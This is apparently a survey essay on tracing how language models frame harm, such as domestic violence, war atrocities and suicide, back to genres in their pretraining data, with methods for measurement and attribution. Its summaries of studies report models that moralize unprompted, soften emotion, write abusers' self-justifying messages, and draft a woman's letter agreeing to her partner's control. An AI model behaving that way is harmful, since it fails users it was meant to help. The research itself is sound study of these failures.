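# Tracing how language models frame harm back to the genres in their pretraining data

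## What it means for a genre to shape how a model describes harm

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a huge collection of documents that developers mostly copy from the public web. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) count about 1.26 billion distinct documents in the public corpus of OLMo 3, a model family. A corpus of that size holds novels, sermons, court hearings, advertisements, forum quarrels and repair manuals, whose writers describe violence differently. A model that has learned from all of them can present the same harm as romantic, as trivial or as a spectacle.

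Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether those presentations can be traced back to particular kinds of documents, and they have only partly answered the question. The answer has practical use because the people who assemble corpora already decide which kinds of text to keep, repeat or throw away. They make those decisions mostly with exam-style benchmarks in mind, and they know little about how the decisions affect the way a model describes a beating.

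### One act in four documents

Take a small set of facts. On a Friday evening Anna tells her partner Mark that she is leaving. Mark grips her wrist and pushes her against the door frame, and the wrist breaks. A neighbour phones the police. Here are four ways of writing that up, none of them from a real document:

- A romance novel: "Mark caught her wrist before she could reach the door, and in his grip she felt how much he feared to lose her. Nobody had ever needed her like this."
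- A police report: "Officers attended a domestic dispute at 21:40 following a call from a neighbour. The female party had sustained a fracture to the left wrist during an altercation."
- A true-crime podcast: "It was a quiet Friday on a quiet street. But behind the blue door a devoted boyfriend was about to snap, and by midnight Anna's life would lie in pieces."
- A leaflet from a support service: "Mark wanted to stop Anna from leaving, so he hurt her, and he broke her wrist. If your partner grabs or pushes you, that is abuse. It is not your fault, and you can ring us at any hour."

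Mark is described as acting in the novel and the leaflet. In the police report, Anna "sustains" a fracture that nobody is described as causing, and the word "dispute" attributes the quarrel to both people. Mark is the subject of "snap" in the podcast, but the word makes the violence sound more like something that happens to him than something he does. Blame shifts with the wording, from Mark's fear of loss in the novel to his purpose in the leaflet. The details differ too. The officer records the time and which wrist was broken, while the podcast host mentions the colour of the door but not the injury, which is also missing from the novel. Only the leaflet ends with something the reader can do.

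Journalists make such choices when they report real deaths. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) compares two descriptions of the same killing, "Husband kills wife" and "Her love for him became fatal", and cites linguistic research in which readers blamed the killer more after reading the plain headline. Grammar alone may shift blame. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) summarizes an experiment by Niemi and Young in which participants read fictional rape reports. Either the victim or the perpetrator was the grammatical subject of about three quarters of the sentences in each report. Readers were more likely to shift some responsibility onto the victim when the victim was the subject of most sentences.

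The evidence on the passive voice is patchier. Henley, Miller and Beazley (1995), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence*, classified 1,501 verbs from news stories and found more passives for rape and murder than for comparison verbs, though the unpleasantness of the verbs could explain the difference. When people read their mock news reports, men but not women rated the perpetrator more responsible after the active version.

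### Framing, and three things it can do to a harm

The four documents differ in their framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) gave an influential definition of the term. To frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means easier to notice and remember. The selection can define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a text need not do all four. The leaflet about Anna does all of them, while the police report defines a problem (a dispute) and does little else.

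A writer frames a harm as much by what they leave out as by what they include. Entman's example is an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent of participants chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people die, 22 percent did. Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers, who bring their own ideas. Presentation and effect are therefore separate questions, and research on tracing is about how texts present harm.

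The moral framing of a harm is the way a text presents it, meaning what gets emphasis, who gets the blame, and how serious or attractive the harm seems. Three kinds matter most here.

Romanticizing a harm means making it appealing or noble, as the novelist does with Mark's grip. *When we stop choosing them*, an article on adolescents' relationships, describes how treating love as chemistry or destiny can make a toxic relationship look thrilling and inevitable instead of chosen. Another article on young people, *It's a Feeling That Makes You Do Anything*, notes that the media often conflate love with jealousy, control and violence.

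Minimizing a harm means making it seem smaller, or nobody's fault. Psychologists have catalogued the ways people do this to get around their own moral standards, which they call moral disengagement. People justify the act, compare it with something worse or give it a milder name. They obscure who caused it, ignore or play down the injury, and blame the person they hurt. This research is about people excusing harmful conduct, but the same categories apply easily to texts. For example, "domestic dispute" is a milder name, and "sustained a fracture" obscures who caused the injury.

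An officer may have good reason for such reserve, since no court has yet heard the case, but courts use similar language even after conviction. *Telling It Like It Isn't*, an analysis of judgments on sexual violence, found that the causes given in the judgments systematically recast deliberate violence as non-deliberate and non-violent. Of these causes, 97 percent were psychologizing explanations, which hid the violence and reduced the offender's responsibility. Language that minimizes harm therefore appears in sober official prose, which a developer filtering a corpus for quality would probably keep.

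To dramatize a harm is to exaggerate it for effect. A broken wrist is serious, but saying that it left a life "in pieces" by midnight is an exaggeration. The same phrase can both dramatize and minimize a harm. The podcast host's "about to snap" adds tension while making the abuser seem less responsible. Level Up's *Media Guidelines for Reporting Domestic Abuse Deaths* object to "snapped" and "crime of passion" because such language obscures sustained, deliberate abuse. Real podcasts are more mixed than the invented one, since a season-long story has room for years of controlling behaviour that a headline leaves out.

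Official guidance on reporting suicide makes nearly the same distinctions. In *Preventing suicide* (2023), the World Health Organization asks journalists to avoid language that sensationalizes, romanticizes or normalizes suicide, and prefers "increasing suicide rates" to "suicide epidemic". Normalizing here means making suicide look like a common reaction to life's circumstances, which is close to minimizing but not quite the same.

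The leaflet also has a frame. It gives Mark's purpose but leaves out his fear of losing Anna and anything else that might seem to excuse him. SETDAB's *Media guidelines to help journalists report on domestic violence deaths* similarly tell reporters to leave out speculative "reasons" and "triggers", to name the crime as domestic violence and to print a helpline number. One can defend the leaflet's selection as the accurate one, but it is still a selection, so anyone measuring a model's framing has to decide which account of the facts to measure it against.

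A writer also can't always change the frame without changing the facts. If a text leaves out the perpetrator, for example, a rewrite can't include him without adding a fact. Minnema and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite news sentences so that more responsibility fell on the killer. When the original sentence hardly mentioned the crime, the model often added plausible details, some of them wrong.

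### Genre, topic and format

Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* distinguishes three perspectives on texts. Someone studying register examines the features found throughout a kind of text and how they serve its purpose and situation. Someone studying genre, in the book's narrower sense, examines the conventions that structure a whole text, such as how a letter opens and closes. Style covers the aesthetic preferences of an author or period. Researchers who work on language models tend to use "genre" loosely for the first two together. That broader sense is more useful here, so in this section a genre is a kind of document with its own purpose and conventions.

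We can expect genres to frame harm differently because their writers have different purposes. A romance novelist needs readers to still love the hero in the last chapter. A podcast host has to keep people listening through the advertisements. A police officer writes for a file that lawyers may read, and a support worker hopes that a frightened person will pick up the phone. Each has a reason to choose different verbs, and when thousands of writers share the same reason, their choices become habits of the genre.

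A genre only tends to frame harm in certain ways, though. Minnema and colleagues worked entirely with Italian news, and they matched 2,571 pairs of sentences about the same case and overlapping events in which perceived blame on the perpetrator was below average in one sentence and above average in the other. A finding that "news" shapes a model's framing would therefore not show which news reporting was responsible.

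Large corpora rarely carry genre labels, but they increasingly carry the topic and format labels from *Organize the Web* (2025). Wettig, Lo and colleagues trained small classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. Topic is what a document is about, and format is the form it takes, including its style, intent and venue. The two are nearly independent in their data. When they grouped pages by similarity, the groups followed topic much more closely than format, so format labels add information that automatic clustering mostly misses.

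Under their rules, literary writing takes the topic of its contents, so a book excerpt about a first date belongs under "Social Life", not "Literature". In a case like Anna's, the romance scene would most likely get the topic "Social Life" and the format "Creative Writing", which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. A chapter from a novel written against domestic violence could get the same two labels. Podcasts and transcripts of court hearings both fall under "Audio Transcript". No label clearly fits the leaflet, though "Customer Support", defined as content by an organization for a general audience, may come closest.

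A scheme from corpus linguistics has similar gaps. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses nine main registers for web text, and its "Narrative" class puts news and blogs together. With either scheme, a researcher can look for the influence of creative writing or of narrative, but not of romance specifically.

### Depicting a harm and endorsing it

The two novels that share a pair of labels differ in whether they endorse the harm they depict, and this difference matters more than genre. Depicting a harm means representing it as happening, while endorsing it means presenting it as acceptable, deserved or admirable. A novelist could write Mark's scene exactly as it appears above and mean it as an indictment. "Nobody had ever needed her like this" is Anna's thought, and two hundred pages later she may recognize it as the thought that kept her in the house.

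Romanticizing harm tends towards endorsing it, but other kinds of framing do not reliably indicate approval. A podcast host can dramatize an assault while condemning it throughout, and a police officer can call it an "altercation" without approving of it.

Developers commonly split long training documents, so a model may process the scene at the door without the reckoning that gives it meaning. Even when a model processes the whole book, it is an open question whether it learns the author's judgment of the scene or only its style.

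The nearest evidence comes from a different subject, animal welfare. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, gave two language models a little further training on short passages about animals, then measured how strongly the models preferred answers favourable to animal welfare. Passages with explicit moral vocabulary strengthened this preference compared with matched passages without it, while concrete sensory description weakened the preference. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models learn a position from text that asserts it, but that a description of a scene teaches them only about the scene.

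If that held for violence between partners, a novel that shows abuse and leaves the judgement to the reader would teach a model little about judging it. But severe depictions of harm also strengthened the preference in the tests, and the printed sample passage states no verdict, so the division between asserting and describing is less clean than the slogan implies. Both models also favoured the welfare-friendly answer on 48 of 50 test items before the extra training, so this is mostly evidence about strengthening or eroding a stance, and weak evidence about creating one.

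### How a genre's habits could become a model's habits

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text. The model receives a stretch of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then checks which token actually came next and adjusts the model so that this token would have been a little more probable. For a document of *n* tokens, the quantity to bring down is the average surprise:

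$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The formula does not distinguish true sentences from false ones, or leaflets from novels. It favours a model that predicts "he was so afraid to lose her" where novelists write it and "sustained a fracture" where police officers do.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but has not been trained as an assistant. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text. Brazilek and Dunn describe it as an increasingly common way to install chosen behaviours with small sets of synthetic (model-written) documents. In the last stage, post-training, developers use example conversations and ratings of answers to turn the model into an assistant.

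Because genres differ in their wording, the opening of a document is a strong clue to how it will go on. Write *c* for a prompt, *x* for a possible continuation and *g* for a genre. If every document in the corpus belongs to one genre, then across the corpus

$$p(x \mid c)=\sum_g p(g \mid c)\,p(x \mid g,c)$$

This equation follows from ordinary probability theory. A well-trained base model approximates the left-hand side whether or not anything inside it corresponds to a list of genres. The right-hand side separates two things a corpus contributes: how likely each genre is, given the prompt, and how writers in that genre tend to continue.

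Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt about Mark and Anna is fiction with probability 0.7 and an official record with probability 0.3, and that a continuation presenting jealousy as love has probability 0.10 in fiction and 0.01 in records. The model should then give that continuation a probability of 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 7.3 percent. If adding the words "Incident report" at the top lowers the probability of fiction to 0.05, the figure falls to about 1.5 percent, even though the corpus is the same.

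A romantic description of abuse can have two explanations. The prompt may have sounded like the start of a romance, in which case the model imitated the genre competently. Or the user may have wanted a plain account, and the model framed the abuse romantically anyway. Only the second case should be called a default. Post-training should make it rarer by pulling the model towards an assistant's voice, but an assistant's sentences about violence still draw on wording from pretraining, and researchers need to measure how much of the romantic framing survives.

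### Three questions about origins

Suppose an assistant, asked for a neutral summary of the case, writes that Mark "lost control". A text search of the corpus might find thousands of podcast transcripts with the same phrase. That would show where the phrase is common, but not whether the model learned it from podcasts, newspapers or judges.

Data attribution methods estimate how much particular training documents contributed to a model's behaviour. Researchers can use them to estimate which documents changed the model's probabilities. These might include court judgments that never use the words "lost control" but regularly explain violence in terms of the offender's state of mind.

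A person assembling a corpus needs to know what the model would write if a genre were missing or its documents were different. Only this question is directly about curation, and high attribution scores do not answer it. Someone could delete every podcast and still get "lost control", because the model also learns that habit from news reports and court judgments. In the invented example, deleting fiction reduces the romantic continuation to 1 percent only if the model's treatment of official records stays the same, and the remaining book reviews and fan forums may still lead the model to write romantic continuations.

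Matlin and colleagues therefore treat their attribution scores as associations and test them by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the effect of chosen documents from a finished model. They study social and scientific reasoning, but the same logic applies to the framing of harm. Unlearning comes closer to answering the curator's question, though a model that has unlearned romance may differ from one that was never trained on it. The direct test is to retrain from scratch on a changed corpus. Myntti and colleagues trained small models this way on single registers, but scored them on general benchmarks that do not measure how a model frames harm.

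Deleting a genre also has different effects from rewriting it. Deleting romance novels from the pretraining data removes the excuse for Mark's grip, but it also removes a lot of ordinary text about how couples talk, quarrel and make up. Rewriting a novel could keep the scene at the door and change how Anna interprets it.

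## Measuring how a model frames harm

Tracing a framing such as "Mark lost control" back to its sources first requires a numerical measure of how the model frames harm. Researchers mostly measure this in one of two ways. They compare the probabilities a model assigns to two prewritten answers, or they let the model write freely and have people or another model code the text.

### Comparing two prepared answers

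The preference score is the average log-probability per token of one answer minus that of a rival answer. For a prompt *c*, an answer A with *n* tokens and an answer B with *m* tokens, it is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(a_t\mid c,a_{<t})-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(b_t\mid c,b_{<t})$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the part of answer A that comes before token *t*. A positive score means that the model gives A the higher average.

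In this example, a prompt sets out the facts about Mark and Anna and asks for a one-sentence summary. Answer A minimizes the harm: "Anna was hurt in a dispute." Answer B states it plainly: "Mark broke Anna's wrist." The table counts each word as one token, leaves out the full stops and uses invented probabilities.

| Answer | Probability of each word in turn | Whole sentence | Average log-probability |
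|---|---|---|---|
| A (minimizing) | Anna 0.4, was 0.5, hurt 0.2, in 0.5, a 0.8, dispute 0.2 | 0.0032 | −0.96 |
| B (plain) | Mark 0.4, broke 0.05, Anna's 0.5, wrist 0.4 | 0.0040 | −1.38 |

The preference score is −0.96 − (−1.38) = 0.42, which favours the minimizing answer, A. With natural logarithms, this means the typical word in A is about one and a half times as probable as the typical word in B, the plain sentence. But B as a whole is more probable than A.

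The disagreement comes from the answers' different lengths. Each additional word multiplies the total probability by a number below one, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. Averaging over words corrects for this, but it also raises the scores of answers with filler words such as "in" and "a", which are easy to predict and have little to do with who hurt whom. Without those two words, A's lead shrinks from 0.42 to 0.17.

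Word choice causes a harder problem. "Broke" might have a low probability because the model tends not to name the act, or just because many other verbs could follow "Mark". Brazilek and Dunn reduced this problem in their animal-welfare test by giving both answers nearly the same vocabulary. That is difficult to do for framing, where the choice between "altercation" and "assault" may be what a researcher wants to measure. Using many pairs helps, as does scoring the same pairs on two models that differ only in their training data. Whatever makes "broke" an unusual word affects both models, so subtracting one score from the other cancels out much of it.

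The preference score has two practical advantages for tracing. The model doesn't have to write anything or follow an instruction, so researchers can score a base model before post-training adds its own influence. The score also registers small changes. Brazilek and Dunn relied on it because their models chose the favoured answer on nearly every item from the start, which left little room for the count of wins to rise.

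But the score covers only the sentences someone thought to include. A model could rank the plain summary above the minimizing one and then, when writing its own summary, produce "Mark lost control", which is neither.

### Coding what a model writes

Researchers measure how a model frames harm by collecting a few hundred open-ended answers and coding each one. The coding manual needs at least four questions. Who is presented as responsible, and is there an excuse for them? Which consequences are mentioned? Is the act made to look loving, noble or exciting? Is the language more intense than the facts support? Suppose the facts include a fracture but no blood, and the model writes the summary "Mark lost control, and a perfect evening ended in blood." A coder might record that the summary excuses Mark, omits the fracture, doesn't make the act look appealing and is more intense than the facts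 support.

Measuring blame requires the most detailed instructions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several ways of hiding it, including using the passive voice, turning verbs into nouns ("The destruction occurred" instead of "The army destroyed it"), and explaining one side's failures by its character and the other side's by circumstances.

A program can count some of these features, but the counts are hard to interpret alone. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) examines 444 passages in which four models reasoned about the war in Ukraine. Russia was the grammatical subject 60 to 66 percent of the time, and "advance into" appeared 77 times near Russia and never near Ukraine. But Russia did invade Ukraine, so some of that imbalance is accurate. To measure framing by counting who acts in a text, a researcher also needs an account of who actually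 acted.

Word lists have a similar problem. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) groups the output of successive OpenAI models by vocabulary. Groups with "rape" or "raped" among their leading terms appeared in models from GPT-2 to text-davinci-003, and in none of the GPT-4 or GPT-5 models. "Harassment" and "abuse" appeared in eight groups from the newer models, but only in refusals and prohibitions. A program that only counted violent words would have treated those refusals as depictions.

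So somebody has to read the texts, and two readers may disagree. The usual check is to have them code the same texts separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater says "yes" to 90 percent of texts, they would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. If they actually agree on 84 percent, kappa is only 0.11.

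Li, Qu and Chang (2026) got almost exactly this result in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, using a version of kappa for three raters. They held 24 writing sessions with one Gemini model and looked for "dark patterns", behaviours that can quietly narrow a writer's choices. By majority vote, sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) appeared in 91.7 percent of sessions, but kappa was only 0.111 because the raters could not agree on how much was too much. Two rarer patterns are closer to the framing of harm. Tone policing, the softening of intense emotion, appeared in 20.8 percent of sessions with a kappa of 0.630, and moralizing, an ethical lesson nobody asked for, appeared in 25 percent with a kappa of 0.446.

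Concrete instructions seem to help coders agree. In *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova coded 666 answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine for accuracy and for moralizing. Their manual listed signs of moralizing, such as "horrific", "dark chapter in history" or a reminder of the duty to remember. Two coders reached an average agreement of 0.93 on a related scale. The chatbots they tested date from September 2023, so the results are more dated than the method.

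Most large studies now use a model as the judge because people take a long time to read thousands of answers. The model's coding needs to be checked against human raters separately for each code. Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) did this unusually carefully in *Same violence, different answer*. They had two models from different developers code 3,528 replies to a woman in a controlling relationship, and team members settled every disagreement between the models. Ten native speakers with experience in gender-based violence also coded 542 of the replies without knowing which system had written them. Kappa between the automated codes and the human consensus was 0.91 for whether the reply did what the woman asked, 0.80 for whether it named the partner's control and 0.65 for whether it countered her self-blame. Blame was the hardest to code, which makes it harder to trace.

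Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the raters share. If they see only the summary "Anna suffered a broken wrist", they may all code it as neutral, because only a rater who has the facts can notice that the summary leaves out Mark.

### Why a correct verdict does not settle the framing

A model can judge correctly whether Mark did wrong and still give a very different account of why he acted. Asking only for the verdict would be easier than the coding, but it would miss that difference. Tests of moral judgment often ask only for a verdict, and models tend to do well on them.

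In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. The models and the people rated the character of a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They also rated four possible motives: duty, a wish to help, self-interest, and a competitive motive, meaning a wish to harm a colleague.

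The models' average ratings of character across the four versions of the story correlated with those of the smaller group of people at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation rests on only four averages, so these high values are weak evidence that the models judge character as people do. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically.

Both people and the models approved of the physician who reported the fraud, but the models described the physician as kinder and less hostile than people did. When the physician reported the fraud, people's ratings of the physician's wish to help barely changed (−0.01 on a six-point scale), while every model's ratings rose, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People's ratings of the physician's hostility rose by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings changed little or inconsistently.

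Two models could both answer that Mark was wrong to break Anna's wrist, but one might explain that he was terrified of losing her, and the other that he meant to stop her leaving. A test that records only "wrong" gives them the same score.

Whistleblowing is very different from partner violence, and Wu and Dreher collected ratings rather than prose. Many of the models' ratings were also clustered at the top of the scale, which can distort the statistical links between motive and character. Still, the separation between verdict and motive is large enough that anyone measuring framing should code the motives a text gives as well as its conclusion.

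### Violence between partners

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a woman writes that her boyfriend wants to see her location at all times. She asks for help with a letter that apologizes for having refused, accepts all the blame and promises to comply. The researchers sent versions of this request to seven models in nine languages. They coded whether the model wrote the letter, and whether its reply described the boyfriend's behavior as controlling, countered her self-blame and affirmed that the decision was hers. The last three codes add up to an index from 0 to 3.

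Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, declined every time. Among the other five, how often a model refused often did not match how well it recognized the harm. Llama 4 Maverick declined in 82 percent of its replies but averaged only 0.76 on the index. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 2.36 but wrote a letter committing her to sharing her location in 88 percent of its replies. In one of those replies, it called the boyfriend's argument "a form of manipulation" and then drafted a letter saying that she had decided to turn on location sharing.

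A single score for that reply would average two opposite framings. The advice and the letter need separate codes, partly because the boyfriend will read only the letter.

The boyfriend's excuse also affected how often the five models declined. They declined in 45 percent of cases when he claimed only to love her, 67 percent when he claimed to be protecting her, and 45 percent when he said an earlier girlfriend had cheated on him. Presenting the controlling man as the injured party, a common way of romanticizing control, did not make the models decline more often than a claim of love did.

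The results across languages give limited evidence about the influence of the corpus. The five models wrote the letter in 30 percent of English replies and 80 percent of Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined 84 percent of the English requests and 2 percent of the Chinese ones. Chang and colleagues considered two explanations, that some languages have less training text and that the text in some languages reflects a narrower view of partner violence. Neither predicted the order of the languages. Catalan did better than Spanish despite having far less text, and the results for Hebrew and Arabic differed.

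In an earlier paper, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, the same team (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) gave six systems 1,600 prompts each, asking for a first-person message in which an abuser justified some form of digital abuse, such as tracking or threats. Four systems refused fewer than 1 percent of the prompts. Their messages repeatedly minimized the abuse, denied the injury and shifted responsibility, as research on partner violence has found abusers do. Because the prompts asked for a justification, the results show that the models have learned the genre of the excuse, but they are weak evidence of how the models describe abuse by default.

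ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1 percent of the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6 percent. The team wrote 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the victim was a partner ("my wife") or someone outside the relationship ("a stranger"). With the partner wording, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often. These ratios isolate the effect of the relationship, but they do not describe ordinary use because the pairs came disproportionately from situations in which a system had already complied.

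Lyu and colleagues suggest two possible origins. Training corpora may contain stories about couples that describe loving and abusive behaviour side by side in similar language, or words like "wife" may be associated with reconciliation and authority. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and the low refusal rates might equally come from post-training. Tracing ought to show which explanation is right.

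Researchers can also swap the genders of the people involved while keeping the other details the same. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) does this with posts in which people describe their conflicts with someone else. On a ten-point scale, four models rated the harm to the other party 0.29 to 0.47 points higher when that party was a woman, and her control over the situation 0.15 to 0.22 points lower. These shifts are modest, since ratings of the same post typically varied by 0.38 to 1.25 points between runs. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026), Prama, Fudolig and colleagues swapped genders in 475 posts from a relationship forum and found that models recognized abuse less often when a woman was abusing a man. These swaps reveal unequal treatment, but they do not show which of the two descriptions is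 accurate.

### War

The most thorough use of swapping concerns armed conflict. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios of international crimes, such as an attack by one country's forces on a town in another, and swapped the aggressor and the target. Seven models answered 5,600 pairs of prompts. A model judge then scored each pair of answers from 0 to 3 for differences in loaded language, the seriousness of the harm, depth of argument, use of legal standards and assignment of responsibility. The judge read every pair once in each order. The researchers repeated the scoring with a second judge, hid the country names for some pairs and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores.

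Every model treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries or uncontested ones. On a total scale of 0 to 15, the gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for one of the Qwen 3.5 models. Loaded language and responsibility accounted for most of the gap. Rewording a prompt's opening sentence also changed the answers, but swapping the countries added a further 1.24 points of difference.

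For some models, much of the gap came from refusing the task or disputing the scenario for only one of the two countries, which is unequal treatment but not quite framing. Evenness is also a limited ideal, because a model that called every massacre a "security operation" regardless of who committed it would get a perfect score.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on police violence. It would be easy to design one, since reports of police shootings have well-known alternative wordings, such as "officers shot a man" and "an officer-involved shooting occurred".

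### Suicide in conversation and in fiction

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest test in this area in August 2026. Its *Mental Health Evaluation* simulated over 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The models came out between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Transluce checked the judges against human labels and used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make the users more realistic.

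The newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it. They reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But they would still write fiction about suicide, even when details suggested that the story might be about the user. Similarly, in the few cases where they still gave practical help, they tended to treat a farewell note as a writing task. The news site Axios reports in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) that a model may urge the user to seek support and supply the requested story in the same response.

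Transluce describes such stories as a grey area. A model that agrees to write one could describe the grief of the people left behind, or it could make the suicide peaceful and beautiful, which the World Health Organization asks journalists to avoid. The rate at which models agree to write such stories counts both versions alike, so it does not measure framing. To learn whether models romanticize suicide, someone would have to code the stories for how appealing they make it seem and what consequences they show. Transluce has released its transcripts, so other researchers could do this. Many of the simulated users are deliberately difficult cases, so the rates do not estimate how often anything happens in real conversations.

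### Stories nobody asked to be dark

The older models that researchers have examined mostly wrote stories with little danger or romantic jealousy. We might expect their stories to be full of both if the models had reproduced the conventions of thrillers and romance novels wholesale.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all, with prompts that specified only the nationality and the length. Most had the same plot, in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town settles a minor problem by reviving a tradition, and often organizes a festival. Romance was almost absent, and the stories sanitized real conflicts. A story does not minimize harm just by leaving it out, though the omission comes closer to minimizing it when the story is set in a country at war.

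Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, measured how friendly or hostile the relationships between characters were. A program classified each short passage as positive or negative in tone, then marked each pair of characters as friendly or hostile based on the passages they shared. A story's score is the average over all pairs, from −1 (all hostile) to 1 (all friendly). Science fiction by four models scored between 0.235 and 0.659, while 168 science fiction stories by people scored −0.061. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, so their age may explain part of the difference.

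This measure also shows how badly tone can mislead. The romance novelist's version of Mark and Anna is full of tenderness, so a classifier might well mark the pair as friendly, and romanticized abuse would then count as evidence of a positive disposition.

Closer reading finds patterns that such scores don't capture. *Safe but scripted* (Lai, 2026) examines 120 texts about everyday romance, generated by four models from matched prompts for different kinds of couple. None showed open bias, but each kind of couple had its own stock story: two women provided an emotional haven, two men built a future, and a man and a woman followed a traditional template. Although the texts were not about harm, they show that a model can pass a check for offensive content and still rely on a fixed script for people's roles in a relationship.

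The co-writing study by Li and colleagues provides a little evidence about darker material. Moralizing appeared in five of twelve sessions on harmless themes, such as making breakfast, and in one of twelve on a serial killer, a narcissist or a virus. The prompt meant to provoke moralizing was about a hero who has to lie, so responses to it are weak evidence of how the model judges a killer.

### A score needs a stated context

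Nearly all of these measures depend on what the text is for. The sentence "In his grip she felt how much he feared to lose her" may be right for a novel whose narrator is deceiving herself, but it would be dangerous in an answer to a woman asking whether to go back to Mark. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its written rules, which treat stalking presented as romance as a violation but don't prohibit a literary depiction merely for including sexual violence.

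A score is therefore usable only if it is reported with the request, the kind of text the user wanted and the facts available to the model. In the invented example, the preference score of 0.42 is for a neutral summary. If the user had asked for the opening of a romance novel, the same model might get a very different score on the same two sentences, and neither score would be wrong.

The choice of context also determines what tracing can explain. If researchers start from a request for a romance, they may find the documents that taught the model to write romance well. To learn why a model makes excuses for Mark when the user hasn't asked for a romance, they have to start from a request for advice or a plain summary.

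## How influence functions score single documents

An influence function is a data attribution method that estimates how the probability of an answer, such as "Mark lost control", would change if one document had slightly more weight in training. Researchers call the prompt and answer together the query, and the estimate for each document is its influence score. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced it to deep learning in 2017.

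### From a little extra weight to a score

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Let $\theta$ be all the parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ be the model's loss on a document $z$, which is the total negative log-probability it assigns to the document's tokens. In the textbook case, training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over all $N$ training documents.

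Now give document $z$ a little extra weight, $\varepsilon$. The quantity to minimize becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

The optimum shifts slightly, because it is now worth predicting the rest of the corpus a little worse in order to predict $z$ better. At the new optimum, the pull of the extra document and the pull of the corpus balance exactly. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, that balance determines how the parameters move:

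$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ increases with each parameter, so the minus sign moves the parameters in the direction that lowers that loss. $H$ is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which measures how steeply the average loss over the corpus increases as the parameters move away from the optimum. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement smaller in directions where the average loss increases steeply and larger where it hardly changes.

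The last step goes from the parameters to the query. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. By the chain rule, the influence score is

$$I(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

We can absorb the remaining minus sign into the document's gradient. A document's loss is its negative log-probability, so $-\nabla L$ is the direction that makes the document more probable. If we call this the document gradient and $\nabla f$ the query gradient, the score is query gradient × inverse curvature × document gradient. A positive score means that extra weight on the document would make the answer more probable, and a negative score means less probable. Removing a document is the same as giving it negative extra weight, so the formula predicts an effect of the same size in the opposite direction.

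### An example with two parameters

In a hypothetical model with only two parameters, raising either one makes "lost control" more probable at the same rate, so the query gradient is (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (2, 0) and document B has (0, 1). The curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, and the parameters do not interact.

| Document | Gradient | Query gradient × document gradient | Movement of the parameters per unit of extra weight | Influence score |
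|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
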